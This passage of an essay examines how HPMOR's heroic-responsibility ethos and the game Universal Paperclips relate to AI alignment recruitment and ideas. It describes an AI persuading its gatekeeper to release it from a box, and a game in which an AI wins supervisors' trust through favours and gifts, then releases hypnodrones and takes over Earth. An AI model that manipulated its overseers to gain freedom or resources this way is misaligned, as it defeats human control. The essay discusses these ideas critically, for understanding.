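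Polymath's contributors built on each other's partial results, whereas in the exam somebody had the central idea almost at once. In the published solution, Harry magically turns a little of his wand into very thin carbon threads, runs them around his enemies' necks and pulls them tight. The fourth review in the spreadsheet already includes the idea of putting a carbon wire through Voldemort's brain. According to another LessWrong user, somebody had posted the solution on Reddit before Yudkowsky set the exam. The crowd was more useful for finding flaws in the other proposals.

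That is fairly close to how people on LessWrong discuss alignment. Somebody proposes a way to control a dangerous AI, and others try to work out how it would fail. Thousands of people who may never have read a post about AI spent a weekend on the same kind of exercise, or watched others do it.

Not everyone thought the exam was fair. One reader in LessWrong's March 2015 discussion thread had taken the rule that wizards can't transform air, along with Yudkowsky's warnings about new powers, as hints to look for an answer that didn't involve spells, but conceded that an earlier scene about wear on Harry's wand had hinted at one that did. Another, commenting on Gretta's interview ten years later, objected to the lesson itself, arguing that beating a far stronger opponent takes a lot of preparation and that people can't copy a single clever last-minute idea in their own lives.

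### A boxed mind, a binding vow and a mirror

Readers found many parallels to AI in these last chapters, and Yudkowsky clearly intended some of them. His instructions for the exam mention persuading Voldemort to let Harry "out of the box", a reference to the AI-box experiment, a role-play Yudkowsky had run years earlier. In it, one player acts as an AI confined to a sealed computer and tries to talk the other, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. Harry is in the AI's position in the graveyard. One reader doubted that a generally persuasive speech would help him, because success in the role-play had depended on finding a weak spot in that particular gatekeeper.

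Voldemort has good reason to see Harry as dangerous, because a prophecy seems to say that Harry will destroy the world. Before trying to kill him, Voldemort makes him swear a magically binding vow not to destroy it. The vow has to work in situations that Voldemort can't foresee, so it allows Harry to choose a lesser destruction over a greater one, and makes an exception if the vow itself would bring about the end of the world and a trusted friend agrees. A researcher trying to write a rule for an AI that will be cleverer than its makers has much the same problem.

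The story also uses the Mirror of Erised to refer to an idea from alignment. In Rowling's first book, the mirror's inscription, read backwards, says that it shows your heart's desire. In HPMOR it says "coherent extrapolated volition", which is Yudkowsky's name for an early proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, because a machine that granted our wishes as we stated them might do something terrible. Some readers suspected that a confrontation in front of the mirror was an illusion showing Voldemort what he wished for. In the exam, someone proposed that Harry snap his fingers and step out of it.

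These references work best for people who already know the essays. Someone who came straight from Rowling's books would probably take the inscription for a long-winded joke. So the parallels are more likely to have pleased existing LessWrong readers than to have brought in new ones, though people in the discussion threads would have explained them to anyone who asked.

### What Yudkowsky wanted from it

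A week after the exam closed, and four days before the last chapter, Yudkowsky published Author's Note 119. He first asked readers to nominate HPMOR for a Hugo, a science fiction award, and to put him in touch with Rowling so that he could try to publish it as a book and give the profits to a British charity. He then appealed for mathematicians and an executive for MIRI.

Yudkowsky then wrote that MIRI was looking for an executive and mathematicians. The executive had to be able to start and run complicated new projects without supervision. The mathematicians would do technical work on alignment, and one reason he gave for wanting them was that Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for grants on improving the outcomes of AI. The note linked to MIRI's research page, so a mathematics student who had read to the end could go straight there without first going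 through the forum and several hundred essays. It's not known how many people answered.

He also wrote that his fiction had done some harm to the projects he was associated with by attracting sneering from journalists and on social media.

Others have described the book's purpose more confidently than Yudkowsky has. 404 Media says he wrote it "explicitly as a recruiting tool". Wikipedia's article on HPMOR says he wrote it to promote the Rationalist community and its skills, and quotes him saying the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence" while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction.

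Yudkowsky told the same story in July 2025, when a reader of Gretta's interview asked which parts of the book were its point and which only set up something else. He replied that the book grew out of ideas for his own take on Harry Potter fan fiction "rather than some grand scheme". In the first version he imagined, Harry watched in horror as a teacher tortured Voldemort into permanent insanity. He had read dozens of stories in which a troll gets loose in the school and nothing very bad happens, so he decided at once that his troll would eat Hermione.

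That account is about where the plot came from. Nobody asked him about recruitment, and he didn't bring it up. But the interview begins and ends with a request that HPMOR's fans pre-order *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book on the danger from AI, so at least by then, those fans were also an audience for his argument about AI.

The various accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a plot can come to an author unprompted and the author can then fill it with lessons on purpose. Yudkowsky named many chapters after ideas from psychology, so he evidently meant to teach people to reason. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded, representatives of his employer, MIRI, said that for most of its history the institute had worked on community-building and rationality training, among other things, until CFAR and other groups took them over. In 2010, then, Yudkowsky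 was writing in his spare time about something his institute also did at work, but that does not amount to a plan to recruit alignment researchers.

### Why later stories didn't do the same

*Project Lawful* has more AI content than HPMOR but did not recruit more people, which suggests that AI content was not what drew readers to alignment research. Yudkowsky began the story in 2021 with a co-author who writes as lintamande. Its hero, Keltham, comes from a more rational civilisation and wakes up in a fantasy world where the people who take him in are lying to him. The story deals at length with corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. A commenter on Gretta's interview said it also avoids one of HPMOR's faults, because Keltham is visibly wrong about important things from the beginning.

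But *Project Lawful* is hard to get into. It is glowfic, in which authors take turns posting as their characters on a forum, and it is well over a million words long. Another commenter, who likes it, has stopped recommending it because the format puts people off. It also had no ready audience like the millions of Harry Potter fans who were already looking for something to read. Most people who tried it had probably read Yudkowsky before.

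*Mother of Learning*, which the Croatian writer Domagoj Kurmaić serialised online from 2011 to 2020, is much easier to read than *Project Lawful* and very popular with web fiction readers. A young student of magic relives the same month again and again, and uses the time to study, experiment and work out who else is caught in the loop. However, the story doesn't name its lessons after essays, and Kurmaić had no AI forum or research institute for readers to find afterwards, so someone who finishes it and wants more will probably look for another web novel.

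While HPMOR was still appearing, a reader in the LessWrong thread *Anyone else getting the feeling that EY is doing an accelerated wrap up of HPMOR?* predicted that it might be the most important thing anyone there ever did. The reader compared Yudkowsky to Ayn Rand, who would have been "an unknown crank without the novels". The comparison is better than the reader may have intended, because both writers' fans had a way to pursue the ideas beyond the fiction, which very few novelists' readers have. Rand's fans could go on to her essays and then to lectures run by her followers, and Yudkowsky's could go on to the Sequences and a CFAR workshop.

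HPMOR also came out early, when there were few other ways into the field. By 2021, an equally good story would have made less difference.

Counting methods may explain part of the gap. *Project Lawful* could have brought a few dozen people into the field since 2021, and they would be very hard to find unless a survey asked about the story by name.

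## What did the idea of heroic responsibility teach, and whom did it recruit?

Believing that AI might kill everyone isn't enough to make people change jobs. Most LessWrong users in 2014 approved of MIRI's mission, but very few worked in AI. A conversation about school bullies in HPMOR gave readers a reason to act on problems that weren't officially theirs.

In chapter 75, Hermione says the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry answers that telling a teacher doesn't finish the job, and that Hermione would still be at fault if the bullies then beat up a girl called Hannah. It would be no excuse that she followed the school rules, that somebody else was in charge, or that she tried her best, because "you've got to get the job done no matter what." He calls this heroic responsibility. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* page defines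 it similarly and adds that you can't shift any of the responsibility for finishing the job on to others.

Harry makes a claim about action and a claim about blame, and the second is hard to accept literally. A schoolgirl who reports a bully isn't to blame for a teacher's laziness. Many fans read him more loosely. According to HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, Yudkowsky endorsed a Reddit thread about the chapter for its replies, one of which dismisses the question of fault and says that responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it." This reading is more sensible, but the book's word is "fault", and most readers presumably never saw the thread.

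### Reporting a danger

Suppose a technician at a chemical plant finds that a safety valve sticks. Her job is to report faults to the shift manager, so she reports it. The manager thanks her and does nothing.

Under ordinary role responsibility, the technician has done her duty, and if the tank bursts, the investigators should blame the manager. There are good reasons for this arrangement. The manager may know that the tank is empty, or that a new valve arrives on Thursday. A plant where every technician acted on her own judgment of what was dangerous would probably have more accidents.

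By the standard of heroic responsibility, the report is only her first step, and she can't tell herself that the rest is up to the manager. She goes back a few days later and asks what happened. If the answer is bad, she writes to the manager's boss, and then to the safety regulator. She might realise that the manager hates taking advice from juniors and let him think the repair was his own idea. In the end she might shut down the line herself and lose her job over it.

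Heroic responsibility makes a person responsible for an outcome without specifying which means are acceptable. Harry doesn't tell Hermione whether she may lie or break the law, or what she should do if McGonagall turns out to have had a good reason for waiting.

One LessWrong commenter's real-life example of heroic responsibility is E. D. Morel, a clerk at a shipping company in the 1890s. Morel noticed that his firm's ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. Although it wasn't his job to investigate, he worked out that people were taking the rubber by force, and he made it his mission to tell the public and stop it. He is a comfortable example because his methods were very respectable. Another commenter pointed out that many employers dislike such initiative, won't reward it, and may be hiding something that a curious junior employee would find.

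### Yudkowsky's essays on the impossible

Yudkowsky had worked out most of this ethos before he began HPMOR. In the Sequences, he ranks trying to keep improving below making a desperate effort, as if your life were at stake. *Make an Extraordinary Effort* recommends going beyond desperation by doing what nobody taught you to do and other people may not understand. Straining harder will let you lift a heavier weight than usual, but you need another method to lift a truck.

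His main example was his own career. People kept telling him that scientists and investors wouldn't listen to him unless he got a master's degree and a doctorate and published papers on ordinary subjects. He thought this would be a detour of at least ten years, and he doubted that humanity could survive if everyone did everything the normal way. He preferred to look for private money for a small team. Others told him that work on "Friendly AI", his name at the time for aligned AI, was futile because corporations or the military would build the first AIs. He replied that if he believed that, he wouldn't just accept it and move on.

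*Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, from October 2008, goes further and tells readers to set out to solve a seemingly impossible problem, because setting out to try is too easy. Someone who brainstorms for five minutes and rejects every idea has tried, and can stop with a clear conscience. People who call a problem impossible rarely have a proof and mean only that they can't see how to solve it. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the Sequences that a confusing problem may look much easier after a year or two of study. He doesn't want readers to talk themselves into confidence. They should keep in mind exactly why the problem looks hopeless, so that they don't accept a bad solution for comfort, and still intend to solve it. He counted building a Friendly AI among these seemingly impossible problems.

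The essay describes how this way of working hurt him, using the AI-box role-play as its example. He had twice talked a sceptical gatekeeper into releasing him, and people then began to offer him thousands of dollars to do it again. He played three more times, won once, lost twice, and stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. The effort and the defeat wrecked him for two days. He says such effort should be kept for very special occasions. *Make an Extraordinary Effort* also warns that an unconventional idea can go wrong and hurt innocent bystanders.

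Harry's speech to Hermione has no such warnings. Far more LessWrong users had finished HPMOR than had read most of the Sequences, so many people probably encountered the demand for heroic responsibility without the warnings.

### Whom the idea would attract

Anyone who took all this seriously would be unusually ready to abandon a career plan and work outside established institutions. They wouldn't be much impressed by credentials, and they might feel personally responsible for the fate of the world. Yudkowsky recommended most of this in writing, and people around him talked the same way. At a CFAR test session in 2014, an instructor introduced the "aura of destiny", which involved seeing yourself as you would be in 25 years, after saving the world.

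No published survey has asked readers whether chapter 75 led them to change careers, so any claim that it did is a guess. LessWrong lists several dozen posts on heroic responsibility, dated from 2008 to 2026, by writers including Nate Soares, who went on to run MIRI, and Alex Turner, who read HPMOR as an undergraduate. The list shows that people in the field found the subject worth writing about, or at least that someone thought their posts belonged under that heading, but not that Harry's speech influenced Soares or Turner.

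The speech may have attracted people who already agreed with it. The writer of the podcast notes learned the same view of responsibility from his parents, long before HPMOR, and began to doubt their religion partly because God didn't seem to live up to it. If many readers were like him, the book attracted people who had always felt that nobody was in charge, gave them a name for the feeling, and led them to a forum that discussed a huge and neglected problem. That could have mattered a great deal for the field even if the book didn't change anyone's character.

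The distrust of credentials was milder in practice than in the essays. Turner moved into safety research without leaving his PhD programme. Yudkowsky himself hoped to recruit Mathematical Olympiad competitors for MIRI, and an Olympiad medal is a fairly conventional credential.

### Work that was nobody's job

Role responsibility works badly when a problem falls under nobody's role. In 2008, work on AI risk offered almost no jobs and no prestige, and a sensible supervisor would have advised against it. Academics who published and companies that built products were doing their jobs, but nobody's job included checking whether a much more capable AI would do what people wanted, so somebody had to start that work without being asked.

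A commenter on a LessWrong post about sidekicks argued that if only one hobbit in the Shire in *The Lord of the Rings* cares about destroying the ring, you want that hobbit to be Frodo, who would set off alone. Samwise would probably settle for a lesser mission that already had a leader. But in a community that functions, the commenter thought, a few effective heroes are better than many ineffective ones. The Shire example is a strong argument for heroic responsibility at least in 2008, when the alignment field was in a similar position. Today's field has research managers and competitive admissions, so the comparison no longer fits.

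An ethos that motivates people to take on a problem doesn't guarantee that they will solve it. MIRI's mathematical research was ambitious, but by MIRI's own account it failed.

### Heroes and sidekicks

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse, wrote *The Importance of Sidekicks* after years around LessWrong feeling that something was wrong with her because she wanted only to be a sidekick. The "aura of destiny" exercise had left her stuck until a friend asked whether she could be like Samwise, whose loyalty is the reason Frodo succeeds. She thought there might be too few heroes trying to save the world, but there certainly weren't enough competent people helping them. She suspected that the community's talk of heroes was driving such people away, and she had thought about leaving too.

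Her complaint is partly practical. A research group needs people to run the payroll, keep the computers working and organise the visas, and it will do these things badly if it only admires those who want to save the world single-handedly. Yudkowsky more or less conceded the point in the comments, where he apologised for any part he had played in making people focus on heroes and wrote that "you need a lot of nonheroes per hero."

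Another comment on *The Importance of Sidekicks* defends heroic responsibility by separating it from the leading role. The commenter often took on logistical chores, even though he could argue that his talents lay elsewhere, because otherwise something important wouldn't get done. He thought this was what Yudkowsky meant, and that Dixon-Luinenburg was the best example of it he had ever met. His reading fits chapter 75 quite well, since the job there is to protect some girls from bullies and it doesn't matter who gets the credit. A nurse who keeps ringing the laboratory until somebody finds the missing blood result is doing what Harry asks for. But Harry complains that Hermione isn't thinking like a heroine, and a teenager could understandably take that as a call to greatness.

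Other commenters disliked the whole scheme. One worried that self-declared heroes could easily exploit people who saw themselves as sidekicks. Another doubted that anyone could tell a real Frodo from the admirable non-heroes, fools and charlatans. A third recommended ordinary employment, in which you assist somebody until six o'clock and then go home. Dixon-Luinenburg answered that in her limited experience leaders were more often afraid of pushing their helpers too far. That may be true of considerate leaders, but the first commenter was worried about exploitative ones. If you believe that the fate of the world depends on one person's project and that your part is to be loyal to them, it becomes very hard to refuse longer hours.

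### Exhaustion and guilt

A conscientious reader who believes that everything that goes wrong is their fault will always have something to feel guilty about and no natural point at which to stop working. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* calls the track record of heroic responsibility "quite bad", even leaving aside FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 badly damaged effective altruism. The commenter, who admits to often thinking this way, complains first that the idea predictably leads people to take on more than they can manage. This is one person's impression, and there don't seem to be any figures comparing burnout among people who hold the idea with burnout among equally ambitious people who don't.

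*Useful vices for wicked problems*, a blog post about researching questions with no clear method, gives nearly the opposite advice to Yudkowsky's. The author recommends shrinking from a problem that seems impossible when you feel tempted to focus on it and solve it anyway, and lists this advice under self-preservation.

In a series of blog posts on replacing guilt, Soares has tried to keep the ambition and get rid of the guilt. He argues that guilt is a poor source of motivation, and that people do better when they work for something because they care about it. When you think you "should" do something, you can ask what you want and what you would have to give up for it, and drop the obligation if you find you don't want it. After a failure, you can use it to decide what to change next time, without punishing yourself. This is close to how the Reddit reply interpreted chapter 75. The approach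 probably works best for people who can already care about a problem without blaming themselves, and they were not the people most at risk.

Yudkowsky also showed the danger of heroic responsibility in the novel. After Hermione dies, McGonagall tries to take some of the blame. Harry tells her that it is useless to blame a part of the system that won't change, so he blames himself. In HPMOR's *Chapter 91*, Severus Snape, who has some experience of this himself, asks Harry whether he means to declare his life a ruin with nothing left in it but vengeance. Harry says no, starts to explain what he still has, and stops. An adult reader can see that the boy is in a terrible state, but a lonely sixteen-year-old may have found it magnificent rather than alarming.

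### The unilateralist's curse

Even kind, well-rested people can do harm if each of them acts alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group, because the person who most overestimates its value can take it without the others' agreement.

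Suppose ten researchers independently discover a way to make AI systems much more capable, and publishing it would do harm. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would be good. Each therefore has a 90% chance of keeping quiet. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is

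1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

| People who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If the ten had agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of publication would be about 0.015%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases.

Heroic responsibility encourages the opposite. Most people who find that nine colleagues disagree with them will hesitate, and may be relieved that the decision isn't theirs, but Harry tells Hermione that someone else being in charge is no excuse. The independence assumption also may not hold, because people who have all read the same essays are likely to make the same mistakes. If the ten researchers' judgements matched perfectly, the chance of publication would fall back to 10%, but if one decided to publish, all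 ten would, and none of them would object.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history doesn't support the case for conformity, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. The same arithmetic also applies to good acts. Suppose ten people each have only a 10% chance of recognising that an act would do a lot of good. If each can act alone, there is a 65% chance that somebody does it, but if they need a majority, it will almost never happen. Morel's campaign and working on alignment in 2008 were arguably both acts of this kind.

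Acting alone on this ethos is fairly safe when starting research and much less safe when the act is irreversible. Someone who mistakenly spends five years on alignment theory loses those years, but someone who mistakenly publishes a dangerous method can't take it back, and most of the harm falls on other people. Yudkowsky once told a friend of his younger brother's to break rules only with an overwhelmingly good reason, but the most mistaken of the ten researchers will think he has one.

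Defenders add that Yudkowsky has written a great deal about moral lines that people shouldn't cross however high the stakes, and that heroic responsibility applies only within them. One critic on LessWrong finds this too risky to rely on. Boards, courts and informed consent already limit the damage that biased people can do, and it isn't clear that self-restraint can replace them when individuals are also telling themselves to get the job done no matter what.

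### AI companies

The same critic thinks heroic responsibility, or something like it, helped produce the present race between AI companies, each of which believes it is justified because it is trying to save the world. Some evidence supports this. Yudkowsky's own plan in 2008 was for a small, privately funded group to build the AI, so the idea of making the dangerous thing first to make it safe was there from the beginning. Shane Legg was an early LessWrong user who gave talks about the risks of AI before he co-founded DeepMind.

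*What just happened?*, by an alignment researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, collects the reasons people at these companies gave for building more capable systems. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was leading OpenAI's work on larger language models in 2019. He told the journalist Karen Hao he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences." Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, argued that faster progress in algorithms would be safer because it would leave a smaller stock of unused computing power that could suddenly be put to use after a later breakthrough. The researcher believed this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that stock.

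In Anthropic's first paper, several of the company's founders and their coauthors described building a general language assistant as a way to work on alignment directly. They wrote that if one can try to address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so." This sounds a lot like Harry, though the resemblance could easily be a coincidence. Neither this passage nor the remarks by Amodei and Altman mention heroic responsibility.

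More ordinary motives could also explain why people went into AI. *What just happened?* attributes much of its author's decision to join OpenAI to the appeal of money, prestige and closeness to power. He thinks many people in the field badly want to do something that feels important, and so favour arguments that justify doing it. A founder who had never heard of HPMOR could have reasoned that somebody was going to build the technology and it had better be him, an argument people have long made about profitable ventures.

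Some defenders of heroic responsibility think the companies show what happens without it. They say that someone who felt responsible for the outcome would turn down power and money when they got in the way, and would keep working on the same problem after it went out of fashion. They also doubt that founding a company is a responsible way to keep control of a dangerous technology, since a chief executive who comes to think the company is bad for the world can't just switch it off. The critic answers that if even Yudkowsky set out to build a world-changing AI himself, other people will predictably misuse the idea in the same way.

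*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, takes a position between these. A commenter agreed that the trait doesn't ensure good results but still saw it as a sign of moral strength. The ethos most plausibly made the companies' founding easier to justify without being the main reason for it. It probably also made it harder for people who shared it to object. If you believe that good people must do whatever it takes, you can't complain that a rival founder has ignored the usual limits. You have to argue that he is wrong about the consequences, which he will be prepared to dispute.

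### The Zizians

Critics of heroic responsibility sometimes mention the Zizians, a small group that formed around a blogger known as Ziz. According to press reports, Ziz attended CFAR events in the Bay Area and later fell out bitterly with CFAR and MIRI. The reports link the group to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont between 2022 and 2025, including those of two of its associates. Prosecutors charged several people with murder, but it is for the courts to establish what each defendant did. In August 2025, federal prosecutors said they would seek the death penalty in the Vermont case, which concerns the shooting of a Border Patrol agent.

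The group took some of its ideas and vocabulary from the Rationalist community, including the belief that the stakes were enormous and that most people were failing to act on what they knew. It combined these with militant veganism and Ziz's own theories about the mind. One LessWrong commenter used the case to argue against telling people too loudly to optimise for what they believe is good, because an unstable person may hear it and become radicalised. The commenter thought some people seem to interpret "work hard" as "do something violent". A writer with a large young audience could reasonably worry about this.

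We can't infer much about HPMOR's audience from the Zizians. Hundreds of people in the 2014 census had finished the book, and they were only a fraction of its readers. The Zizians were perhaps a dozen people, who had also been through years of isolation and personal conflict. Testing whether the ethos makes violence more likely would require comparing HPMOR's readers with similar people who had never read it, and with so few violent cases, even that comparison might be inconclusive.

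## What does a player learn from Universal Paperclips?

In HPMOR, Yudkowsky showed readers how to think and told them what they were responsible for. *Universal Paperclips* has very little text and no characters to explain anything. The player presses buttons and watches numbers go up, so any lesson about AI has to come from the game's rules.

### How Lantz came to make it

Incremental games started partly as jokes about other games. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a history of Lantz's game, names two parodies as the game's main inspirations. In *Progress Quest* (2002), the player creates a fantasy hero, who then fights monsters without any further input. In *Cow Clicker* (2010), by the game scholar Ian Bogost, the player gets a cow and may click it once every six hours. Bogost wanted to show how empty the popular Facebook games of the time were. When Lantz, whose own studio made social games,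 suggested ways to make it more fun, Bogost replied, "no, that's the point, Frank."

By 2013 other designers were making clickers that people enjoyed without irony, such as *Cookie Clicker* and *Kittens Game*. Lantz told GamesBeat that he loved *Kittens Game* and wanted to make a smaller game with the same overlapping systems. He also wanted to learn JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. He had read Bostrom and often visited LessWrong, which gave him a theme. He expected the project to take a weekend, but it took nine months.

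He did most of the work, but his wife Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the equations for the game's growth, and the game designer Bennett Foddy built its space battles. Lantz released it on 9 October 2017. Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, and that most of them finished it. *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018) cites Lantz's figure of about 1.2 million players by the following April, and the total later reached two million. Hardly any of these players can have gone into alignment research.

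### Clips, money and trust

The player starts with a thousand inches of wire and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each press turns an inch of wire into a clip, which goes on sale at 25 cents. An early screen in the 50 Years of Text Games history shows 37 clips made, 29 unsold, and $2.00 in the bank. The player can sell clips faster by lowering the price, or raise demand through marketing. For about $5, the player can buy an AutoClipper, which makes clips without clicking.

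Until the player has made 2,000 clips, this could be a game about running a small factory. Then the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled" appears. The player is an AI, and human supervisors decide how much computing power it may have. Each unit of trust lets the player add either a processor, which produces operations faster, or memory, which stores more of them. The player uses operations to complete projects such as better machines and catchier slogans.

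The supervisors grant trust when output reaches certain milestones. The fan-written Universal Paperclips Wiki lists some of them as 21,000, 34,000, 55,000 and 89,000 clips. Each is the sum of the two before it, so every new unit of trust takes about 1.6 times as many clips as the last. The player eventually needs 100 units, which would take far too long to earn by making clips.

Doing favours for humans is much quicker:

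| Project | Trust gained |
|---|---|
| Cure for male pattern baldness | 20 |
| Solution to global warming | 15 |
| World peace | 12 |
| Cure for cancer | 10 |

All four become available once the player completes the project Coherent Extrapolated Volition, named after the alignment proposal whose name Yudkowsky also wrote on HPMOR's magic mirror. The project requires 500 units of creativity, among other things, and gives the player one unit of trust. Late in this stage, the player can also give the supervisors money. The first gift is $500,000, and each later gift is twice the previous one.

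The player trades shares, buys out a rival called Global Fasteners for $1 million, and pays another $10 million for a full monopoly. One marketing project uses "neuro-resonant frequencies" on customers and leads to the hypnodrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". They require 70,000 operations and do nothing until the player has 100 trust and releases them. The screen then flashes, and a message says that all of Earth's resources are now available for making clips.

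### Why the number explodes

As a simplified example of what reinvestment does, suppose a machine makes one clip per second and costs 100 clips. A player with 100 machines who never buys another will make 100 clips every second, or 360,000 in an hour, so the total grows in a straight line.

Another player starts with the same 100 machines and spends every clip on more of them. In the first second they make 100 clips, enough for one new machine, so the factory grows by 1%. It grows by 1% of its new size in the next second, and so on. Ignoring fractions of a machine, the number of clips per second after *t* seconds is

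100 × 1.01^t

| Time | Clips per second, nothing reinvested | Clips per second, everything reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 39,000 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 15 million |
| 1 hour | 100 | 360 quadrillion |

The universe in Lantz's game holds enough matter for 30 septendecillion clips, a three followed by 55 zeros. At 1% growth per second, the second player would be making that many clips per second in under three and a half hours.

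Growth in the real game is slower and much less steady, because prices rise and resources run out. Unlocking clip factories costs 100 million clips, but a player who already owns 18 has to pay 22 quadrillion for the next one. An essay in Vice describes running out of wire with no money to buy more, and notes that a few bad upgrades can leave a player waiting for days. According to the essay, this is hardly the runaway growth that believers in a technological singularity predict.

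Still, most players will see a number they spent an hour increasing become too small to matter. Lantz told GamesBeat that people have no natural feel for exponential growth and that a good clicker lets them "feel the weight" of it. When PCGamesInsider.biz asked him about *Star Maker*, Olaf Stapledon's novel about the whole history of the cosmos, he said the novel's effect was exactly the one he wanted. A feel for exponential growth is probably what the game teaches best, and that lesson doesn't depend on anyone's views about AI.

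### Earth, then everything else

Trust, money and public demand vanish from the screen without any explanation of what happened to the people. Schmalzer's *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (2019) explains that the player sees only what is useful to the AI for making clips, and humans are no longer useful. Even before this, the player can push demand up to 30,000% without finding out what sort of world would want so many paperclips.

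The science fiction writer Charles Yu took the game as a warning that humans won't be the protagonists of a machine takeover, and that the takeover may not resemble a story. Yudkowsky praised the game's silence about humans for a different reason. He told Wired that there is no long fight with them because the AI is too smart for that, and that it builds the hypnodrones but waits until it is ready to release them. This is a fair account of the plot, but the player waits because the release button doesn't work until they have 100 trust.

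In the next stage, the player turns the planet into paperclips. One screen shows 5.9 octillion grams of matter still available, about the mass of the Earth. Harvester drones collect the matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories built out of paperclips make more paperclips. The player also has to build enough solar farms to power the drones and factories. Computing power now comes from the drones, and a slider sets how much of their time they spend computing instead of working. When the Earth's matter runs out, the player uses 5 octillion clips, along with a lot of operations and stored electricity, to leave for space.

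In space, the player designs probes that copy themselves. The player divides a limited number of points, called probe trust, among speed, exploration, replication, protection from hazards and factory building. More trust makes better probes, but some probes undergo "value drift": they stop caring about paperclips and become Drifters. A late screen shows 2,385 probes launched and 77.6 octillion descendants, of which 5.9 octillion, or about 8%, have drifted. At that point the player has explored less than 0.01% of the universe. The player can learn to fight the Drifters once there are a million of them.

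After the player has won and used up all the matter, the Emperor of Drift sends a message saying that the Drifters speak "from deep inside yourself" and offering exile in a new world. If the player accepts, the game starts again in another universe with a 10% bonus. If the player refuses, they eliminate value drift for good, then dismantle the remaining probes, drones, factories, processors and memory, and make the last hundred or so clips by hand with the original button.

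The Vice essay's writer refused the offer, found the dismantling close to body horror, and saw accepting as giving up on the goal. A standard argument about AI is that a maximizer wouldn't give up its goal. Yudkowsky compares it to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone killed and can see what he would do after taking it. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer won't rewrite itself to care about people, because that would mean fewer paperclips.

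But the Emperor's offer leaves the AI's goal unchanged and gives it somewhere else to pursue it. A real maximizer would compare the relatively few clips it could still make from its own machinery if it refused with the 30 septendecillion more it might make if it accepted. It would also have to consider whether the offer was honest, whether a simulated universe contains real paperclips, and whether the Drifters would take the existing ones apart. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the agent as valuing each clip for every second it lasts, so losing the old clips would count heavily. The game's counter records only how many clips the player has made, and most players presumably decide by whether they feel like starting again.

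### An argument in the form of rules

Lantz was attempting what Bogost calls procedural rhetoric, which is persuasion through the rules of a game or program. *Cow Clicker*, for example, makes players wait six hours to click a cow, rather than telling them that Facebook games waste their time. If the persuasion works, players reach that conclusion themselves by noticing what the rules have got them to do.

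Nearly everything the player acquires in *Universal Paperclips* is a means to something else. Money buys wire and machines. Trust lets the player add processors and memory, which produce the operations needed for the next project, and all of it serves to make more clips. The player learns about instrumental convergence this way without hearing the term. The genre as a whole shows it even better than this one game does, since *Cookie Clicker* players who want only cookies also buy factories and mines. Strategy game players have behaved like this for decades, and the Vice essay matches players' habits to the drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted for advanced AIs, including efficiency, self-improvement and hoarding.

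The player also ends wars and cures cancer to persuade people that the AI means well, and finds that curing baldness earns twice as much trust as curing cancer. This is a comic illustration of the orthogonality thesis, because the AI needs great ability to do these things and its goal is still to make paperclips.

It's less clear that playing the game shows the thesis is true. Lantz sees the player as in the AI's position, but players don't want paperclips. They want to see the next stage, feel clever, or put off other work, and they stop when they get bored. They are much closer to the humans in Yudkowsky's argument, who plan well for paperclips because an alien is paying them. Two million players have shown that people can pursue paperclips well for other reasons, but few people doubted that. Critics dispute the next step, that a machine could want paperclips for their own sake and be just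 as capable, and no human player can test it.

Schmalzer makes the stronger claim that players of *Universal Paperclips* enter a trance-like state in which they learn to "think like the computer". In most games, the player's role in the rules differs from their role in the story. Under the rules they are a set of inputs to a program, while in the story they might be a plumber rescuing a princess. In *Universal Paperclips* the two roles match, because the player follows a program's rules while playing a program. Schmalzer borrows the idea of the "machine zone" from Natasha Dow Schüll's research on slot machine gamblers, who describe a trance in which they forget their worries and their bodies and feel that the machine is playing by itself. A clicker game produces a similar state because its numbers keep rising even when the player is away.

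Schmalzer then partly qualifies this claim, because the player has a screen, a mouse and numbers in a readable font, none of which a computer needs to deal with itself. The player therefore gets an impression of a machine's point of view, in a form that Lantz designed for humans. The slot machine comparison also raises a problem that Schmalzer doesn't dwell on, which is that we don't expect gamblers in a trance to understand slot machines better afterwards, however absorbed they are.

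Bogost had already run into that problem with *Cow Clicker*. More than 50,000 people played it in its first few months, and many enjoyed it. The rules made them do what he was criticising, but they didn't notice the criticism.

### What players took away

Y Combinator's interviewer asked Lantz whether the average player reflects on the game in the way he hoped, and Lantz answered that he might be describing "something that's not really happening". Nobody seems to have surveyed players about this. Reviews are the next best evidence, but reviewers are a poor sample of players because their job requires them to find something to say about the game.

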